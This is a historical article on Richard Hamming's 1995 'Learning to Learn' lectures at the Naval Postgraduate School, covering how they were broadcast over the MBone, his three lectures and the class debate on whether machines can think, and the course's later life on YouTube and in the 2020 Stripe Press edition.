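# Richard Hamming's 1995 "Learning to Learn" Lectures and Their Later Reception

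## The 1995 course and how it was recorded

*Learning to Learn* was a graduate course that the American mathematician Richard Hamming taught at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California. Between 28 March and 6 June 1995, two NPS students filmed all 31 lectures and broadcast them live over the Internet. Hamming also wrote the course up as a book, *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering: Learning to Learn*, which Gordon and Breach published in 1997. Most of the lectures concern computing, mathematics and the conduct of a research career, but three, given in April, discuss whether machines can think.

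Hamming (1915–1998) took his doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1942 and went to Los Alamos in 1945 to do numerical calculations for the atomic bomb. He then spent thirty years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, according to *Learning to Learn* (2004), a set of Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) slides drawn from his curriculum vitae. His best-known work there was on error-correcting codes. The sender adds redundant bits to a message by a rule, which lets the receiver find and repair a corrupted bit without asking for the message again. According to NPS's *Hamming Resources*, the Association for Computing Machinery gave him its Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, in 1968 for this and for his work on numerical methods and automatic coding systems. He joined NPS in 1976 and stayed until he died.

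Many people know Hamming better for his talk "You and Your Research", about why so few scientists do work that lasts, than for his codes. In *You And Your Research*, Hamming (1986) argued that luck explains less than people suppose, because the same people keep having it. He put more weight on courage and on steady, well-aimed effort, which he thought compounds like interest. A blog post titled *Richard Hamming* wrongly places the 1986 talk at NPS. J. F. Kaiser, who transcribed the tape, recorded that Hamming spoke on 7 March 1986 to some 200 people at Bell Communications Research (Bellcore) in New Jersey. The mistake may come from the NPS archive, whose entry for Hamming and Kaiser (1986), *You and your research*, lists the school as publisher, although the abstract correctly names Bellcore. Hamming gave versions of the talk from at least 1979 and repeated it every year in his NPS course,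 where it closed the 1995 series. The versions have since been mixed up, and a booklet of Hamming's *You and Your Research* (1986) has the Bellcore date on its cover but opens with the first words of the chapter in the 1997 book.

### What the course was for

The Naval Postgraduate School listed the course as EC4000, "Learning to Learn: Future of Science and Engineering", according to *MV4000 Hamming*, its catalogue entry for the successor course. The students were nearly all military officers working towards a master's degree, about 15 per cent of them from foreign services. In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, Hamming (1997) told them that "style of thinking is the center of the course" and warned them not to mistake the technical material for the content.

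In the opening lecture, Hamming (1995) said that he had studied great scientists since Los Alamos, and that many people who worked just as hard had little to show for it. He attributed the difference mainly to style, which he said "cannot be put into words", so he would give examples and let the class infer the rest. Most of the examples came from his own career. He admitted that this sounded like bragging, but he had found that abstract advice came across as pious words. He compared himself to a running coach, who can criticize a stride but cannot run the mile, and to a painter whose pupils will not become great painters if they copy him exactly. He told the officers that his own methods would not make him successful if he were starting again in 1995, and that theirs would be out of date by the time they were in charge.

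One piece of that first lecture shows the method at work. Hamming took two common sayings, that knowledge doubles every 17 years and that 90 per cent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now, and asked whether they could both be true. Suppose that the number of scientists grows as $e^{bt}$ and that each produces knowledge at a constant rate. Doubling in 17 years then means $e^{-17b} = 1/2$. If a scientist's life lasts 55 years, the living share of all scientists is

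$$1 - e^{-55b} = 1 - 2^{-55/17} \approx 0.89,$$

which is close enough. The sum also forced him to decide what "the lifetime of a scientist" meant, and he valued that as much as the answer. Then he ran the same growth forward. Science had perhaps 10,000 specialties; 340 more years would bring twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, and so ten billion specialties. Nobody believes that, so the growth has to stop somewhere and the past is a poor guide. In the meantime an officer who had a child at 34 could expect that child to meet four times as much knowledge at college. Half of what the school taught would be obsolete in 15 years. Learning to learn was the only answer he had.

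The schedule in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Hamming on Hamming* (the students' nickname for the course) runs roughly from machines to people. A lecture on the digital revolution followed the orientation, then three on the history of computers and three on artificial intelligence. The technical lectures in the middle covered n-dimensional space, coding theory, error-correcting codes, information theory, digital filters (four lectures) and simulation (three). Fiber optics, computer-aided instruction, mathematics and quantum mechanics had one lecture each. The last seven lectures were about judgment: creativity, experts, unreliable data, systems engineering, "You Get What You Measure", "How Do We Know What We Know" and "You and Your Research".

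### Sending it over the Internet

The lectures were recorded because Tracey Emswiler, a Navy lieutenant studying for a master's degree in information technology management, needed a case study. In *Internetworking*, Emswiler (1995) set out to show that the Internet could carry a complete course to viewers anywhere, after hearing a multimedia expert tell a conference that it could not. The Navy had a practical interest in the question because it spent heavily on bringing scattered personnel to a few classrooms.

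She used the MBone, or Multicast Backbone, which grew out of experiments at two 1992 meetings of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets the Internet's technical standards. On the ordinary Internet, a sender had to transmit a separate copy of every packet to each viewer. Sound took about 64 kilobits per second and video 128, so eight viewers would have filled the 1.5-megabit line that commonly joined a site to the network. With multicasting, the sender transmits one stream and routers copy it for the receivers. Few routers could do this in 1995, so sites on the MBone set up workstations as multicast routers, which passed packets to one another through "tunnels" across the ordinary Internet. Each packet carried a counter that fell every time it went through one of these machines. A starting value of 16 kept a broadcast local, and 127 sent it around the world. The whole world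 shared about 500 kilobits per second of MBone capacity, and one Hamming lecture used nearly two-fifths of that. Users announced their plans on a mailing list to avoid conflicts.

Emswiler looked at several rooms and chose a new auditorium beside Melville Hall, which had the best acoustics, good light, close to 100 seats and a projection booth. It was unfinished and had no network connection. Staff and a contractor ran a link to the booth, where she installed a Silicon Graphics workstation, a video camera on a tripod, a television monitor and a VCR that taped each lecture during transmission. After the first day of tests, somebody left the camera on overnight, and it overheated and failed. From then on she worked from a checklist, which called for recording two lectures per tape at the best recording speed, starting the VCR three minutes before each lecture, and using only red and black markers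 at the board, because the camera could not focus on blue.

The sound came from a wireless microphone on Hamming's tie, which picked up noise if it was placed too high and left him inaudible if it was too low. It was the only microphone, which mattered little while he lectured and students kept quiet. But in the third AI lecture, a class debate, he passed it around the room and sometimes forgot he was no longer wearing it, so some of his own remarks weren't recorded.

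Of the 31 lectures, 25 went out live worldwide on schedule. Three more clashed with a World Wide Web conference in Germany that needed the same capacity. Emswiler sent those live only to the local area and played the tapes to everyone else at about four in the afternoon, and that week drew more listeners than any other. The last three went out a week late. In the first week of May, the transmitting workstation was losing half the packets. The school's staff took days to trace the problem to an NPS mainframe with faulty software, which was responding to every multicast packet with a message of its own. The losses stopped when they cut the mainframe's tunnel. Such faults should not have affected the tapes, since the VCR was in the booth with the camera.

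Remote viewers saw a rougher version, in which the picture changed between once every five seconds and five times a second. Emswiler therefore learned to hold a wide shot while Hamming paced and to stay on the board for three or four seconds at a time, which probably explains some of the stillness of the surviving videos. She counted an average of ten remote listeners, with a low of 3 and a high of 33, and about five people almost always tuned in. Her printed list for the information theory lecture of 25 April has 33 entries, including the University of Oslo, a site in Lyon and the Naval Research Laboratory. Six of the entries are machines at NPS itself, one of them her adviser Don Brutzman's, so the distant audience was smaller than 33. Brutzman's own course page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *The Art of Doing SCIENCE and Engineering*, gives an Internet attendance of five to forty, with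 about thirty students in the room. Emswiler's numbers are more trustworthy because she wrote them up within months and printed a list. Brutzman called the project the first complete global multicast of a full-quarter class, while Emswiler more carefully called it the first documented attempt.

### Hamming in front of the camera

Hamming told Emswiler that he needed a couple of lectures to relax and then took a "so what?" attitude to the cameras. He had asked her to film the students as well, because he thought remote viewers would tire of his face. He usually chatted with a student or two before class, but for the recorded lectures he came early to have the microphone fitted and then sat quietly collecting his thoughts. When a recording mistake ruined a tape, he gave the lecture again to an empty room.

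Because the 1995 lectures were broadcast over the Internet, Hamming left out portions that dealt with the students' military experience, so the recordings are a somewhat trimmed version of what officers heard in other years. In the opening lecture he still reminded the class that the Navy was paying for them and wanted its money back, and he worked out how much more knowledge a future chief of staff would need. Emswiler suspected that the broadcast might also have made students less willing to speak. Hamming replied that classes of 60 or 70 never discuss much, and she had no student feedback to settle the question.

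Hamming agreed to an experiment in distance learning, though he had doubts about it. Asked whether it was a door to the future of education, he answered "yes and no". He felt that something about a live human being was lost through the medium, though he could not say what. He thought that a class behaves differently from a student watching alone, and that people watching a screen become passive, as they do with television, and stop arguing with the teacher. A fixed hour in a room also makes them turn up and prepare. Still, he considered distance learning better than nothing for students who had no alternative. A class of 30 might be better than a class of 60, but that does not help the students whom the smaller class turns away.

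Hamming was harder on computer-aided instruction, in which the machine does the teaching. His lecture on it of 16 May (Hamming 1995, in *Hamming, Learning to Learn*) began with the old story that there is no royal road to geometry. The matching chapter of the book makes the argument at length, centring on the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to do better when they believe that someone is making a change for their benefit, whatever the change is. Nearly any new teaching method will therefore look good in a trial. A friend who ran PLATO, a computer teaching project at the University of Illinois, told him that its pupils came out about 10 per cent ahead. Hamming asked whether that meant 10 per cent once or 10 per cent on every course, compounding. The friend did not know, and he had done nothing to account for the Hawthorne effect either.

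Hamming accepted that machines could teach the multiplication tables and train pilots, where the aim is a fast conditioned response. He was "very skeptical" about their use in higher education, chiefly because nobody could say what an educated person was, so nobody could tell whether a machine had produced one. He admitted that this objection applies to human teachers too.

### The course, the tapes and the book

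Hamming must have had a draft of his 1997 book by the sixth of the 1995 lectures, so the book is not a transcript of the videos. In that lecture, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, given on 7 April 1995, Hamming (1995) told the class that his material would be "somewhat different than it is in the book, but not too different". Emswiler's thesis cites a set of his course notes from the same month, with almost the same title as the book, and the passage she quotes from them appears nearly word for word in the book's first chapter.

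The course was older than both the tapes and the book. The NPS archive holds sessions of Hamming's *Learning to Learn* (1990, an approximate date), and on 30 April 1990 he gave the whole school a guest lecture that covered many of the same ideas. Brutzman (2006), in *Course Introduction*, roughly agrees, dating the first presentation to the early 1990s. In the preface to the book, Hamming explained that friends had pressed him for years to write the course up, and that the lectures changed from year to year and often followed what the students wanted to hear about. The tapes therefore record the course as he gave it in one year, and the book is his own written version.

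The book has 30 chapters, while the course had 31 lectures, because the lecture of 2 June, "How Do We Know What We Know", has no chapter. (Brutzman's page gives the number of lectures as 30, perhaps by counting chapters.) The class debate took up a full session in April 1995, but the corresponding chapter is two pages long. The book is therefore good evidence of what Hamming thought in those years, but only the recording is good evidence of what he told the class. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Create transcripts of Hamming course videos*, the school has since begun to transcribe the videos, partly so that scholars can compare his spoken words with the printed ones.

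## The three lectures on whether machines can think

Hamming ended the book's chapters on hardware and software with remarks on the limits of each. Discussing the limits of applications led him to artificial intelligence and the question of which human tasks a computer could also do. The Naval Postgraduate School's schedule lists the three AI lectures on 7, 11 and 13 April 1995, and chapters 6 to 8 of the book cover the same material.

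It is harder to establish what Hamming said in the room. The archive's summary of the first lecture starts in his speaking voice and, after an ellipsis, continues with the opening paragraph of chapter 6. The summary of the second lecture is the opening of chapter 7 with "this book" changed to "these Lectures", followed by the note "broken audio track?". It is unclear from the note whether the fault is on the tape or only in the online copy. There are also slides for all three lectures. They have Hamming's name on the title page but are dated 20 April 2003, five years after his death, and they mix his material with later additions, most of them unmarked.

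### 7 April: ego, symbols and the smallest thinking program

Hamming told the class that he had spent much of the previous night and that day thinking about the subject and asking friends what they really believed. He said the underlying problem "is your personal ego". Everyone knows that machines calculate faster, more cheaply and more reliably than people and never get bored, but people do not like to feel inferior to something they built. The book makes this point only at the end of chapter 7, where it adds that we also feel the opposite temptation, to believe in thinking machines because they could help us so much. Having a motive for a belief does not make the belief false, and if both sides have one, neither can dismiss the other on that ground.

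Hamming thought that either prejudice would do an officer serious harm. Certainty that machines cannot think would make the officer slow to use them, while the opposite belief would lead to "a first class failure". He preferred to ask to what extent machines can think, or which of life's burdens they could lift. He gave the example of a vehicle exploring Mars. A round-trip signal can take 20 minutes or more, so if the ground falls away under the front wheels, the vehicle must respond sensibly before anyone on Earth knows what has happened.

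He also warned that "computers manipulate symbols, not information". The bits in a machine have no meaning of their own; the same string can be a number or a letter, depending on what the program does with it. He argued that we all believe we know what information is, but nobody can define it well enough to turn the definition into a program. By the end of chapter 6 he had found "learning", "ideas" and "decisions" just as fuzzy. In chapter 10 he wrote that even Claude Shannon's information theory is simply a theory of strings of symbols. He did not conclude that a device which only handles symbols cannot think.

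The philosopher John Searle did argue something like that, and the slides for this lecture, Hamming's *Artificial Intelligence I* (2003), mention him. In Searle's "Chinese room", a person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English instructions for matching incoming Chinese symbols to outgoing ones, and so answers questions without understanding them. The slides then list four positions from the physicist Roger Penrose, ranging from "all thinking is computation" to the view that no science can explain awareness, with the religious objections to AI placed under the last. Chapters 6 to 8 mention neither man. Both had published by 1995, so Hamming could have talked about them, but it is more likely that whoever made the slides added them.

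The slides give an explicit warning, "Hamming doesn't discuss this", only for the Turing test. But chapter 6 of his book describes Alan Turing's proposal that a program thinks if an average person, typing to it over a teletype line, cannot tell it from a human being. Hamming objected that science normally starts with the easier problems. He may have skipped the passage in the lecture, or whoever wrote the slides may have missed it.

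Hamming's own easier problem was to find the smallest program that he would believe could think. If he cut such a program in two, neither half could think, or it would not have been the smallest. He thought about this every night as he went to bed, and after a year he had got nowhere. He decided that it was the wrong question and that thinking might be a matter of degree. His failure is weak evidence for this, since a sharp boundary could exist and be hard to find. But the exercise does show that if thinking is a yes-or-no property, adding one instruction must at some point turn a program that does not think into one that does.

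The definitions he had heard from others were no better. In a discussion at Bell Laboratories in the late 1940s, someone said that a machine could not have organic parts. Hamming replied that this ruled out wood, then asked about a frog's nervous system kept alive and used as a storage device. A Jesuit-trained engineer defined thinking as what humans can do and machines cannot, which Hamming wrote "solves the problem once and for all, apparently".

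### What the game programs prove

Since definitions led to stalemate, chapter 6 turns to what programs had done. AI researchers liked games because the rules and the criteria for success are clear. Hamming worked through tic-tac-toe on a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 cells, where a player wins by filling any straight line of four. There are 76 such lines: 48 parallel to an edge, 24 diagonals within flat layers, and 4 diagonals through the center between opposite corners. The eight corner cells and the eight central ones lie on seven lines each, and every other cell lies on four. The program therefore tends to open on one of those 16 cells. It chooses at random because an opponent could probe a predictable player for weaknesses.

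The player then applies four rules in order: complete a line that already holds three of their own pieces, block a line that holds three of the opponent's, take a fork, which makes a win on the next move certain, or block the opponent's fork. After these there are only heuristics, which often work but guarantee nothing. A player with two pieces on an open line can add a third to force a reply, and a series of forcing moves may end in a fork. But starting too early gives away the initiative, and starting too late lets the opponent attack first. Hamming knew of no exact rule for the timing.

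Hamming did not claim that this program learned or was original. He used it to show how people build such programs, with firm rules first and vague ones after them. He had set aside flat tic-tac-toe because it has a known drawing strategy, and playing from a known strategy is not thinking, "so we believe at the moment". But Oren Patashnik had shown in 1980, with a computer's help, that the first player can always win on the cube. By Hamming's standard, playing that game had therefore already stopped counting as thinking, although the programs that played it had not changed. The 2003 slides put the game on a flat 4 × 4 grid, so the point is lost.

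Hamming relies more on Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM. It chose moves with a formula that gave fairly arbitrary weights to factors such as control of the center, mobility and pinned pieces. Samuel copied the program, changed one or more weights slightly, had the two versions play, say, ten games, and kept the winner. The machine continued adjusting the same weights until small changes no longer helped, then moved to others, and repeated the cycle. In Hamming's account, it became much better than Samuel and beat a Connecticut state champion.

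Hamming noted that the winner of ten games was only probably the better program. The sum is easy to do. If the change made no difference at all and no games were drawn, the altered version would still win six or more out of ten with probability

$$\frac{210+120+45+10+1}{2^{10}} = \frac{386}{1024} \approx 0.38,$$

so the procedure would keep more than a third of its useless changes. It works because it runs for a long time. (The slides call it a genetic algorithm. The book does not, and a single program competing with a modified copy of itself is closer to trial and error.)

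Hamming asked, "Is it not fair to say, 'The program learned from experience'?" The usual objection is that a programmer told the program how to learn. He answered that a geometry teacher does the same with a pupil, who arrives unable to solve the problems and leaves with a program for solving them. Perhaps people start with a larger program than a new machine does.

This answers the objection as stated, because if being taught how to learn disqualifies a machine, it disqualifies the pupil too. But it does not show that the two kinds of learning are alike. Samuel had chosen which factors the formula would weigh, and in Hamming's description the program only adjusted their weights. It could give mobility more weight than Samuel had expected, but it could not add a factor he had left out. The example therefore establishes learning within limits that someone else had set, and one of the students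 brought up those limits six days later.

### 11 April: working with machines, and the triangle

Chapter 7 is mostly about computers as aids to intellectual work. Hamming wrote that what people and machines can do together "is the type of AI that I am interested in". Composers could hear a piece at once instead of waiting years for an orchestra to play it. A program for chemists listed possible routes to a compound, with their costs, reaction times and yields, for the chemist to explore. James Slagle's 1961 program did calculus integrals about as well as the average engineering undergraduate at MIT. The slides for this day, Hamming's *Artificial Intelligence II* (2003), follow the chapter almost point by point, perhaps because their maker had no usable audio or because the lecture kept close to the book.

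Hamming worked out the case of medicine in the most detail. A machine does not forget rare diseases, and he thought it would probably do better in the long run than the average doctor, who treats most of the patients. But a doctor who takes due care and is still wrong is not legally liable, while a program's error can be traced, and it is unclear whether to sue the programmer or the experts who supplied the rules. He predicted that a human doctor would stand between patient and machine for a long time. He was gloomier about work, because he expected machines to take over routine jobs and doubted that many coal miners would make useful programmers, however good the training.

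The chapter's evidence for originality is a program's proof of the school geometry theorem that if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the angles at its base. Most pupils draw a line down the middle and show that the two halves match. The program that Hamming described drew no line and instead compared the triangle with itself, read in the other direction. If B is the top of the triangle and A and C are the base corners, then AB equals CB, BC equals BA, and angle B equals itself. Two sides and the angle between them agree, so triangles ABC and CBA are congruent, and angle A equals angle C.

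According to Hamming, the programmers had not known this proof, although it was in a footnote in his copy of Euclid. He then explained that the program had instructions to try proving the theorem as given first, and to draw extra lines only when stuck. A pupil taught to work in that order might well find the same proof. In a sense, then, the programmers had put the proof into the program. But teachers put things into pupils too, and Hamming asked his readers what test would distinguish pupils from the program.

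The story that a machine surprised its programmers with this proof is probably wrong. Michael Deakin, a mathematician at Monash University, investigated it in an article on the history of the proof, *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, online 2016). ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012), a blog post on Deakin's findings, reports that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told the *New Yorker* in 1981 that he had produced the proof himself, "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". The Greek geometer Pappus had found it around 320 AD. If Minsky's account is right, Hamming loses his best example of machine originality. His argument about the order of instructions is not undermined, and is even slightly strengthened, because a man following a mechanical routine did arrive at a proof that most pupils never see.

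Hamming also put the question more carefully, in a way that does not depend on the anecdote. A result is logically novel if it does not follow from what was already there, and psychologically novel if it merely surprises someone. A machine that works properly produces only psychological novelty. But once the postulates and the logic are fixed, the rest of mathematics is only psychologically novel too, and a close reading of great discoverers' accounts shows that past experience led them to their discoveries. He doubted whether logical novelty was possible for anyone. The slides define logical novelty as "discovery from independent insight", which is a different idea and undermines the argument, because people plainly do have insights.

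At the end of the chapter he suggested that thinking might lie in how a thing is done. When he watched a child learn to multiply three-digit numbers, he felt that the child was thinking. When he did the same multiplication himself, it felt more like a conditioned response, and when a computer did it, he did not feel that the machine was thinking at all. All three get the same answer. He had a similar complaint about chess, where programs examined millions of positions a second while people reported looking at 50 to 100. Researchers had taken up games to study human thought and had ended up merely trying to win. (He expected a machine to beat the world champion in time. The slides add Garry Kasparov's defeat of May 1997 and call the winning computer "Big Blue", though its name was Deep Blue.)

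Hamming's suggestion that thinking be judged by method is hard to reconcile with a point he made earlier in the chapter. He observed that people regard a task as rote once a program can do it, so a machine can never show them that it thinks. Judging by method makes this worse, because a program's author can lay out its method line by line. The multiplication example also relies on how each case felt to Hamming, who had warned readers over two chapters against trusting such feelings. Still, judging by method can distinguish a person who does a sum with thought at eight from the same person doing it without thought at forty, which a test of results cannot do.

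### 13 April: the class debate

The third session was the only one built on discussion. Emswiler recorded that Hamming told the students to bring thought-out answers to the question "Can machines think?" and sat them in the front two rows, where the camera could easily film them. They passed round his microphone, so the recording missed some of his own remarks. Chapter 8 gives advice for holding such a discussion and some typical exchanges from other years, so the fullest written account of this one is a set of slides, Hamming's *Artificial Intelligence III* (2003). *Artificial Intelligence III* lists 23 points from students, in note form and without names. Only six have a reply from Hamming beside them. For the others, he may have kept quiet or the microphone may have been elsewhere.

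The slides' wording also needs caution, because whoever wrote them added later ideas to a student's remarks. The student compared DNA to a program and predicted that software objects would interact across many machines. Beneath this, the slides add "agents talking to agents in the Semantic Web!" The Semantic Web was a project for making web pages readable by machines, and the web address the slides give for it dates from 2001.

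The first speakers argued that machines cannot think. One said that it takes a thinking person to write a program that simulates thinking, and that a computer has no creative thought. Hamming asked whether Samuel's checkers program had learned. Another said that a computer only executes instructions. A third argued that a computer, unlike a person, cannot leave the paradigms its programmer gave it, which is the real weakness in the checkers example. Hamming replied by asking about child development and whether people are any different. A later student defined thinking as departing from one's program, then wondered whether that departure might itself have been programmed, in people as well as in computers.

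Other students said the difference was that machines don't want anything. One defined thinking as the ability to ask questions, said that questions come from needs, and asked what a computer needs. Another said that a computer can acquire information but never asks why. A third said that "machines, even Marines, can think", but that a chess program is not glad when it wins.

In about a third of the points raised, students granted machines some kind of thought, now or in the future. The most developed of these points described thought as a tool for survival, used to sense the surroundings, anticipate a change, and choose a response likely to succeed. On this view, thinking is a continuum, as Hamming had suggested, and machines are somewhere on it. A student who had already spoken compared the chess program to a fish in a bowl, which makes real choices in a very small world. Chapter 8 describes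 these discussions as generally hostile to machines, though a little less so every year, which fits the 1995 class fairly well.

When a student said that only humans love and hate, Hamming mentioned a story about a robot that had killed a person, asked what a computer with human senses might do, and added that machines can make other machines. The next student objected that we know what a machine made by a machine will be like, but not what a baby will be like. Hamming said that programs can be random too, and that people had usually chosen to make them do exactly as told. He answered the suggestion that computers only simulate thinking by saying that a teacher sometimes feels a class is only simulating intelligence.

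One student asked whether we want machines to think at all. The student did not, because thinking machines would become "just as unreliable as people", and said that we want to control machines, not let them think. Hamming called this a very good point, but said that the aim of AI is for machines to do what we cannot, and asked whether they could in the long run. This hardly answers the objection, because the student was asking what people should want and Hamming described what the field was trying to do. Hamming also regularly cited reliability as an advantage of machines, and the student had noticed that thinking might make them less reliable.

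The last point on the slides is a student's question, which has no recorded reply. The student said that people write the programs that write programs today, and asked what would stop a computer from learning to do it and whether it might then evolve much faster than we did.

### Arguing the other side

Hamming did not try to settle the debate. In the archive's summary of the session, he asks each listener to hold "two discussions with yourself" and to decide why the answer matters for a career. In Chapter 8, he tells readers to state their view clearly, attack it, answer the attack, and keep going until they know what they believe and why. Those who feel sure of one side should argue harder for the other. He said he did not care which view readers ended up with, provided they had good reasons. The second discussion was to be about future uses of computers in their own field. He found that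 people kept describing present uses instead.

He also told them to ask what evidence they would accept that they were wrong. The Jesuit-trained engineer could not have named any, because under his definition anything a machine does stops counting as thinking. Neither could the "hard AI" camp, Hamming's name for those who hold that a suitably programmed machine can do anything a person can. They blamed every failure on programmers who did not yet understand what they were doing, and no number of failures can refute that. Hamming's own list of points for discussion begins with the same excuse, that "it may mean programmers are stupid!", though the next item warns that a belief in thinking machines may be only wishful thinking. In Chapter 6 he asks what a reasonable, practical test of machine learning would be, but he does not propose one in any of the three chapters.

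## From videotape to YouTube and the 2020 edition

By September 1995, three months after the last lecture, Emswiler had sent copies of the tapes to Europe. An overseas participant had asked what the point was of teaching people whose connections were too slow to hear the teacher. In response, a London group in the Multimedia Integrated Conferencing for Europe project (MICE), which was trying out the MBone in Europe, offered to rebroadcast the lectures on a Europe-only channel. MICE was also helping to plan a digital archive on the Web.

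The files would have been large for the time. At the data rates of the live broadcasts, a 50-minute lecture would take up about 72 megabytes and the full series about 2.2 gigabytes. Michael Tiddy wrote an NPS master's thesis in June 1996 on storing and retrieving such material cheaply, and Mark Glover wrote one in March 1998 on distance learning at sea.

Hamming died in January 1998. That year, according to the NPS page on his course, Simon Goerger, Rob Jezek, Mark Evans and Steve Murley recorded the whole series with MBone VCR on Demand, a program that let viewers watch a lecture whenever they wanted. Students were to watch three lectures a week over the campus network, read for about an hour per lecture, and meet weekly for discussion. The meetings partly addressed Hamming's complaint that people who watch a screen stop arguing. Brutzman planned to open the broadcasts to the world after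 a trial quarter, but his page of September 2000 still listed the final steps towards a distance-learning course as unfinished.

NPS later built a web archive of the course, and Brutzman recorded an introduction for it on 30 January 2006. The archive's page for Hamming's first AI lecture links the video to the matching book chapter and the 2003 slides. All three appear under one heading and Hamming's name, which helps explain why people confuse them.

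The school still teaches from the recordings. The current course, MV4000, has three lecture hours, two lab hours and no prerequisites, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's catalogue. The library has added restored copies of the videos to its archive. Its file of Hamming's mathematics lecture is 859 megabytes and runs for 45 minutes and 47 seconds, which gives it about 13 times the data rate of the 1995 broadcast, so the library presumably made the copy from the tapes.

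### YouTube

An account called "securitylectures" put the lectures on YouTube in August 2012. *Richard Hamming's lectures on science, engineering, and learning to learn* (2012), an entry in Upcarta's directory of online resources, dates one video to 9 August. The account published Hamming's "You and Your Research" on 25 August. The description under that video begins with a paragraph from the book, in which Hamming refers to "previous chapters", followed by the NPS archive's text about the course.

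It is unclear whether the "securitylectures" account belonged to someone at the school or to an outsider who copied the text from its website. Anyone in the United States could post the lectures, because the library classes them as works of the federal government, which have no copyright there. NPS has its own YouTube channel for the course, Naval Postgraduate School's "Hamming on Hamming: Learning to Learn", and recommends it for the best-quality versions.

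A saved copy of the YouTube page for "You and Your Research" gives a rough idea of what people watched. That lecture had 88,121 views, about 15 times as many as the first AI lecture, which had 5,884. The copy is undated, but it links to a Royal Institution lecture posted in February 2017 and to Google+, which closed in April 2019, so the figures probably come from between those dates. YouTube also recommended twelve of Hamming's other lectures on the page, including the first AI lecture but not the other two. The first AI lecture had the fifth most views of the twelve. "Error-Correcting Codes" had the most, with 18,605, and "Unreliable Data" had the fewest, with 1,574.

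Some of the gap comes from which lectures people linked to. On 2 May 2014 a user of Hacker News, a forum for programmers and technology founders, posted the "You and Your Research" video, which collected 194 points and 24 comments. Igor Carron had already drawn attention to the rest of the series in April 2013 on Nuit Blanche, his blog about compressive sensing, a method of reconstructing signals from few measurements. He told readers to forget online courses because it was "Hamming Time". He put "You Get What You Measure" and "Error-Correcting Codes" at the top, the latter because he had just covered some papers on the subject. He then listed 28 more lectures, including all three on AI, and left out only "You and Your Research". A reader added a link to scans of the notes in the big folder Hamming has with him in the videos.

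On 1 June 2021 Hackaday, a site for people who build and modify hardware, published an article that again focused on the career talk, "You and Your Research". It highlighted Hamming's advice not to spend time on problems such as anti-gravity and time travel, which would be enormously valuable to solve but which nobody knows how to attack. The article also mentioned that the whole class was on YouTube and recommended it to anyone interested in coding theory.

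James Clear, who wrote the self-help book *Atomic Habits*, brought the opening lecture to a different audience by posting a transcript, Hamming's *learning to learn by richard hamming* (1995). In it, Hamming promises to talk about "digital fillers", a transcription error for "filters" that gives NPS a reason to make its own transcripts.

### The Stripe edition

Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe, reissued Hamming's book on 26 May 2020 as a 432-page hardback, according to the bookseller Porchlight Books' listing, *Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (2020). The new edition has more than 70 redrawn graphs and charts and a foreword by Bret Victor, a designer and engineer who founded the research group Dynamicland. On its page for the book, Stripe Press describes the rest as the "original 1996 compilation" of Hamming's lectures, so readers in 2020 got the AI chapters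 as he wrote them in the 1990s.

Sources disagree about the date of the original. Stripe Press, the Porchlight listing and the 2020 booklet of Hamming's "You and Your Research" all give 1996. Brutzman's page gives 1997 in its full citation of the Gordon and Breach edition, and it is the better evidence because he taught from that edition soon after it came out. Hamming may have finished the compilation in 1996 for publication the following year. That would fit Stripe's wording, though not the listing's "originally published in 1996". (A WorldCat library record for Hamming's book adds a puzzle of its own by labelling the Stripe version the fourth edition.)

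Stripe Press says that people can train themselves to have world-changing ideas and that Hamming offers a manual for doing so. It calls the book "a provocative challenge to anyone who wants to build something great". The longer blurb that booksellers carry adds that a capacity for learning and creativity is open to everyone. This marketing copy gives reasons to buy the book but does not explain why a payments company chose to publish it.

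In *Experts gather to talk about the impact of Richard Hamming* (2020), Devon Zuegel and three friends discussed the book and its appeal to people in technology. One of them, the scientist Michael Nielsen, said that there are many good books about research culture, but that none of the others seemed to have caught on with Silicon Valley's makers and founders. The software engineer Andy Matuschak thought this one had because Hamming is so often doing hands-on work, on filter circuits or programs, which felt like Matuschak's own working day. Zuegel added that programmers are always building tools to help them build the next tool, and that Hamming treats his habits and surroundings the same way.

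### Victor's foreword

In the *Foreword*, dated December 2018, Victor calls the book a "delightfully earnest parody of a textbook". He argues that its chapters on digital filters and error-correcting codes are meant to teach the style of thinking that produced those subjects, rather than the subjects themselves. In his view, it is seldom useful to discuss thinking in the abstract, but one can discuss how to think about a specific subject such as digital filters. Hamming had told his own students much the same.

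One example that supports Victor comes from the chapter on n-dimensional space, and Corin Wagen, in *Book Review* (2023), retold it. Take a square with sides of length 4, put a circle of radius 1 in each quarter, and fit a smaller circle into the gap in the middle so that it just touches the other four. The same construction works with spheres in a cube, and in any higher number of dimensions. In n dimensions the outer spheres have their centers at a distance of √n from the middle, so the radius of the inner sphere is

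$$r = \sqrt{n} - 1.$$

The inner sphere's radius is about 0.41 in two dimensions. In four dimensions the inner sphere is as large as the others, in nine it touches the sides of the box, and in ten its radius is 2.16 and it sticks out. A designer choosing ten quantities is working in a ten-dimensional space, and the calculation gives readers good reason to distrust mental pictures formed in three dimensions.

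The method worked less well for Wagen in the chapters on digital filters. Hamming had described the book's mathematics as "window dressing", but Wagen lacked the background and found these chapters hard to understand. Matuschak, by contrast, had put three stars in the margin midway through one. The technical chapters may well teach a way of thinking, but only to readers who can follow the technical material.

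Victor's second claim is that greatness, as Hamming understood it, is "more a practice than a trait". He raises an objection himself, that science is a social enterprise and advances through the work of many people whose names nobody remembers. Hamming's career is an example of this social side of science. He was in effect an in-house consultant who spent his days on other people's problems, often mundane ones, and Victor says all his celebrated inventions grew out of them. He kept his door open and had lunch with anyone he could learn from or argue with.

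Victor accepts all this, but he also thinks nobody could share an office with Claude Shannon, or work beside the statistician John Tukey, without seeing that such people were extraordinary. Hamming wanted to know why. He decided it was less genius than virtuosity, which they had learned and he could learn too. By his own account, he then outdid more talented and better-equipped colleagues. Victor adds "or so his narrative goes", but still has Hamming conclude that if he could do it, anyone could.

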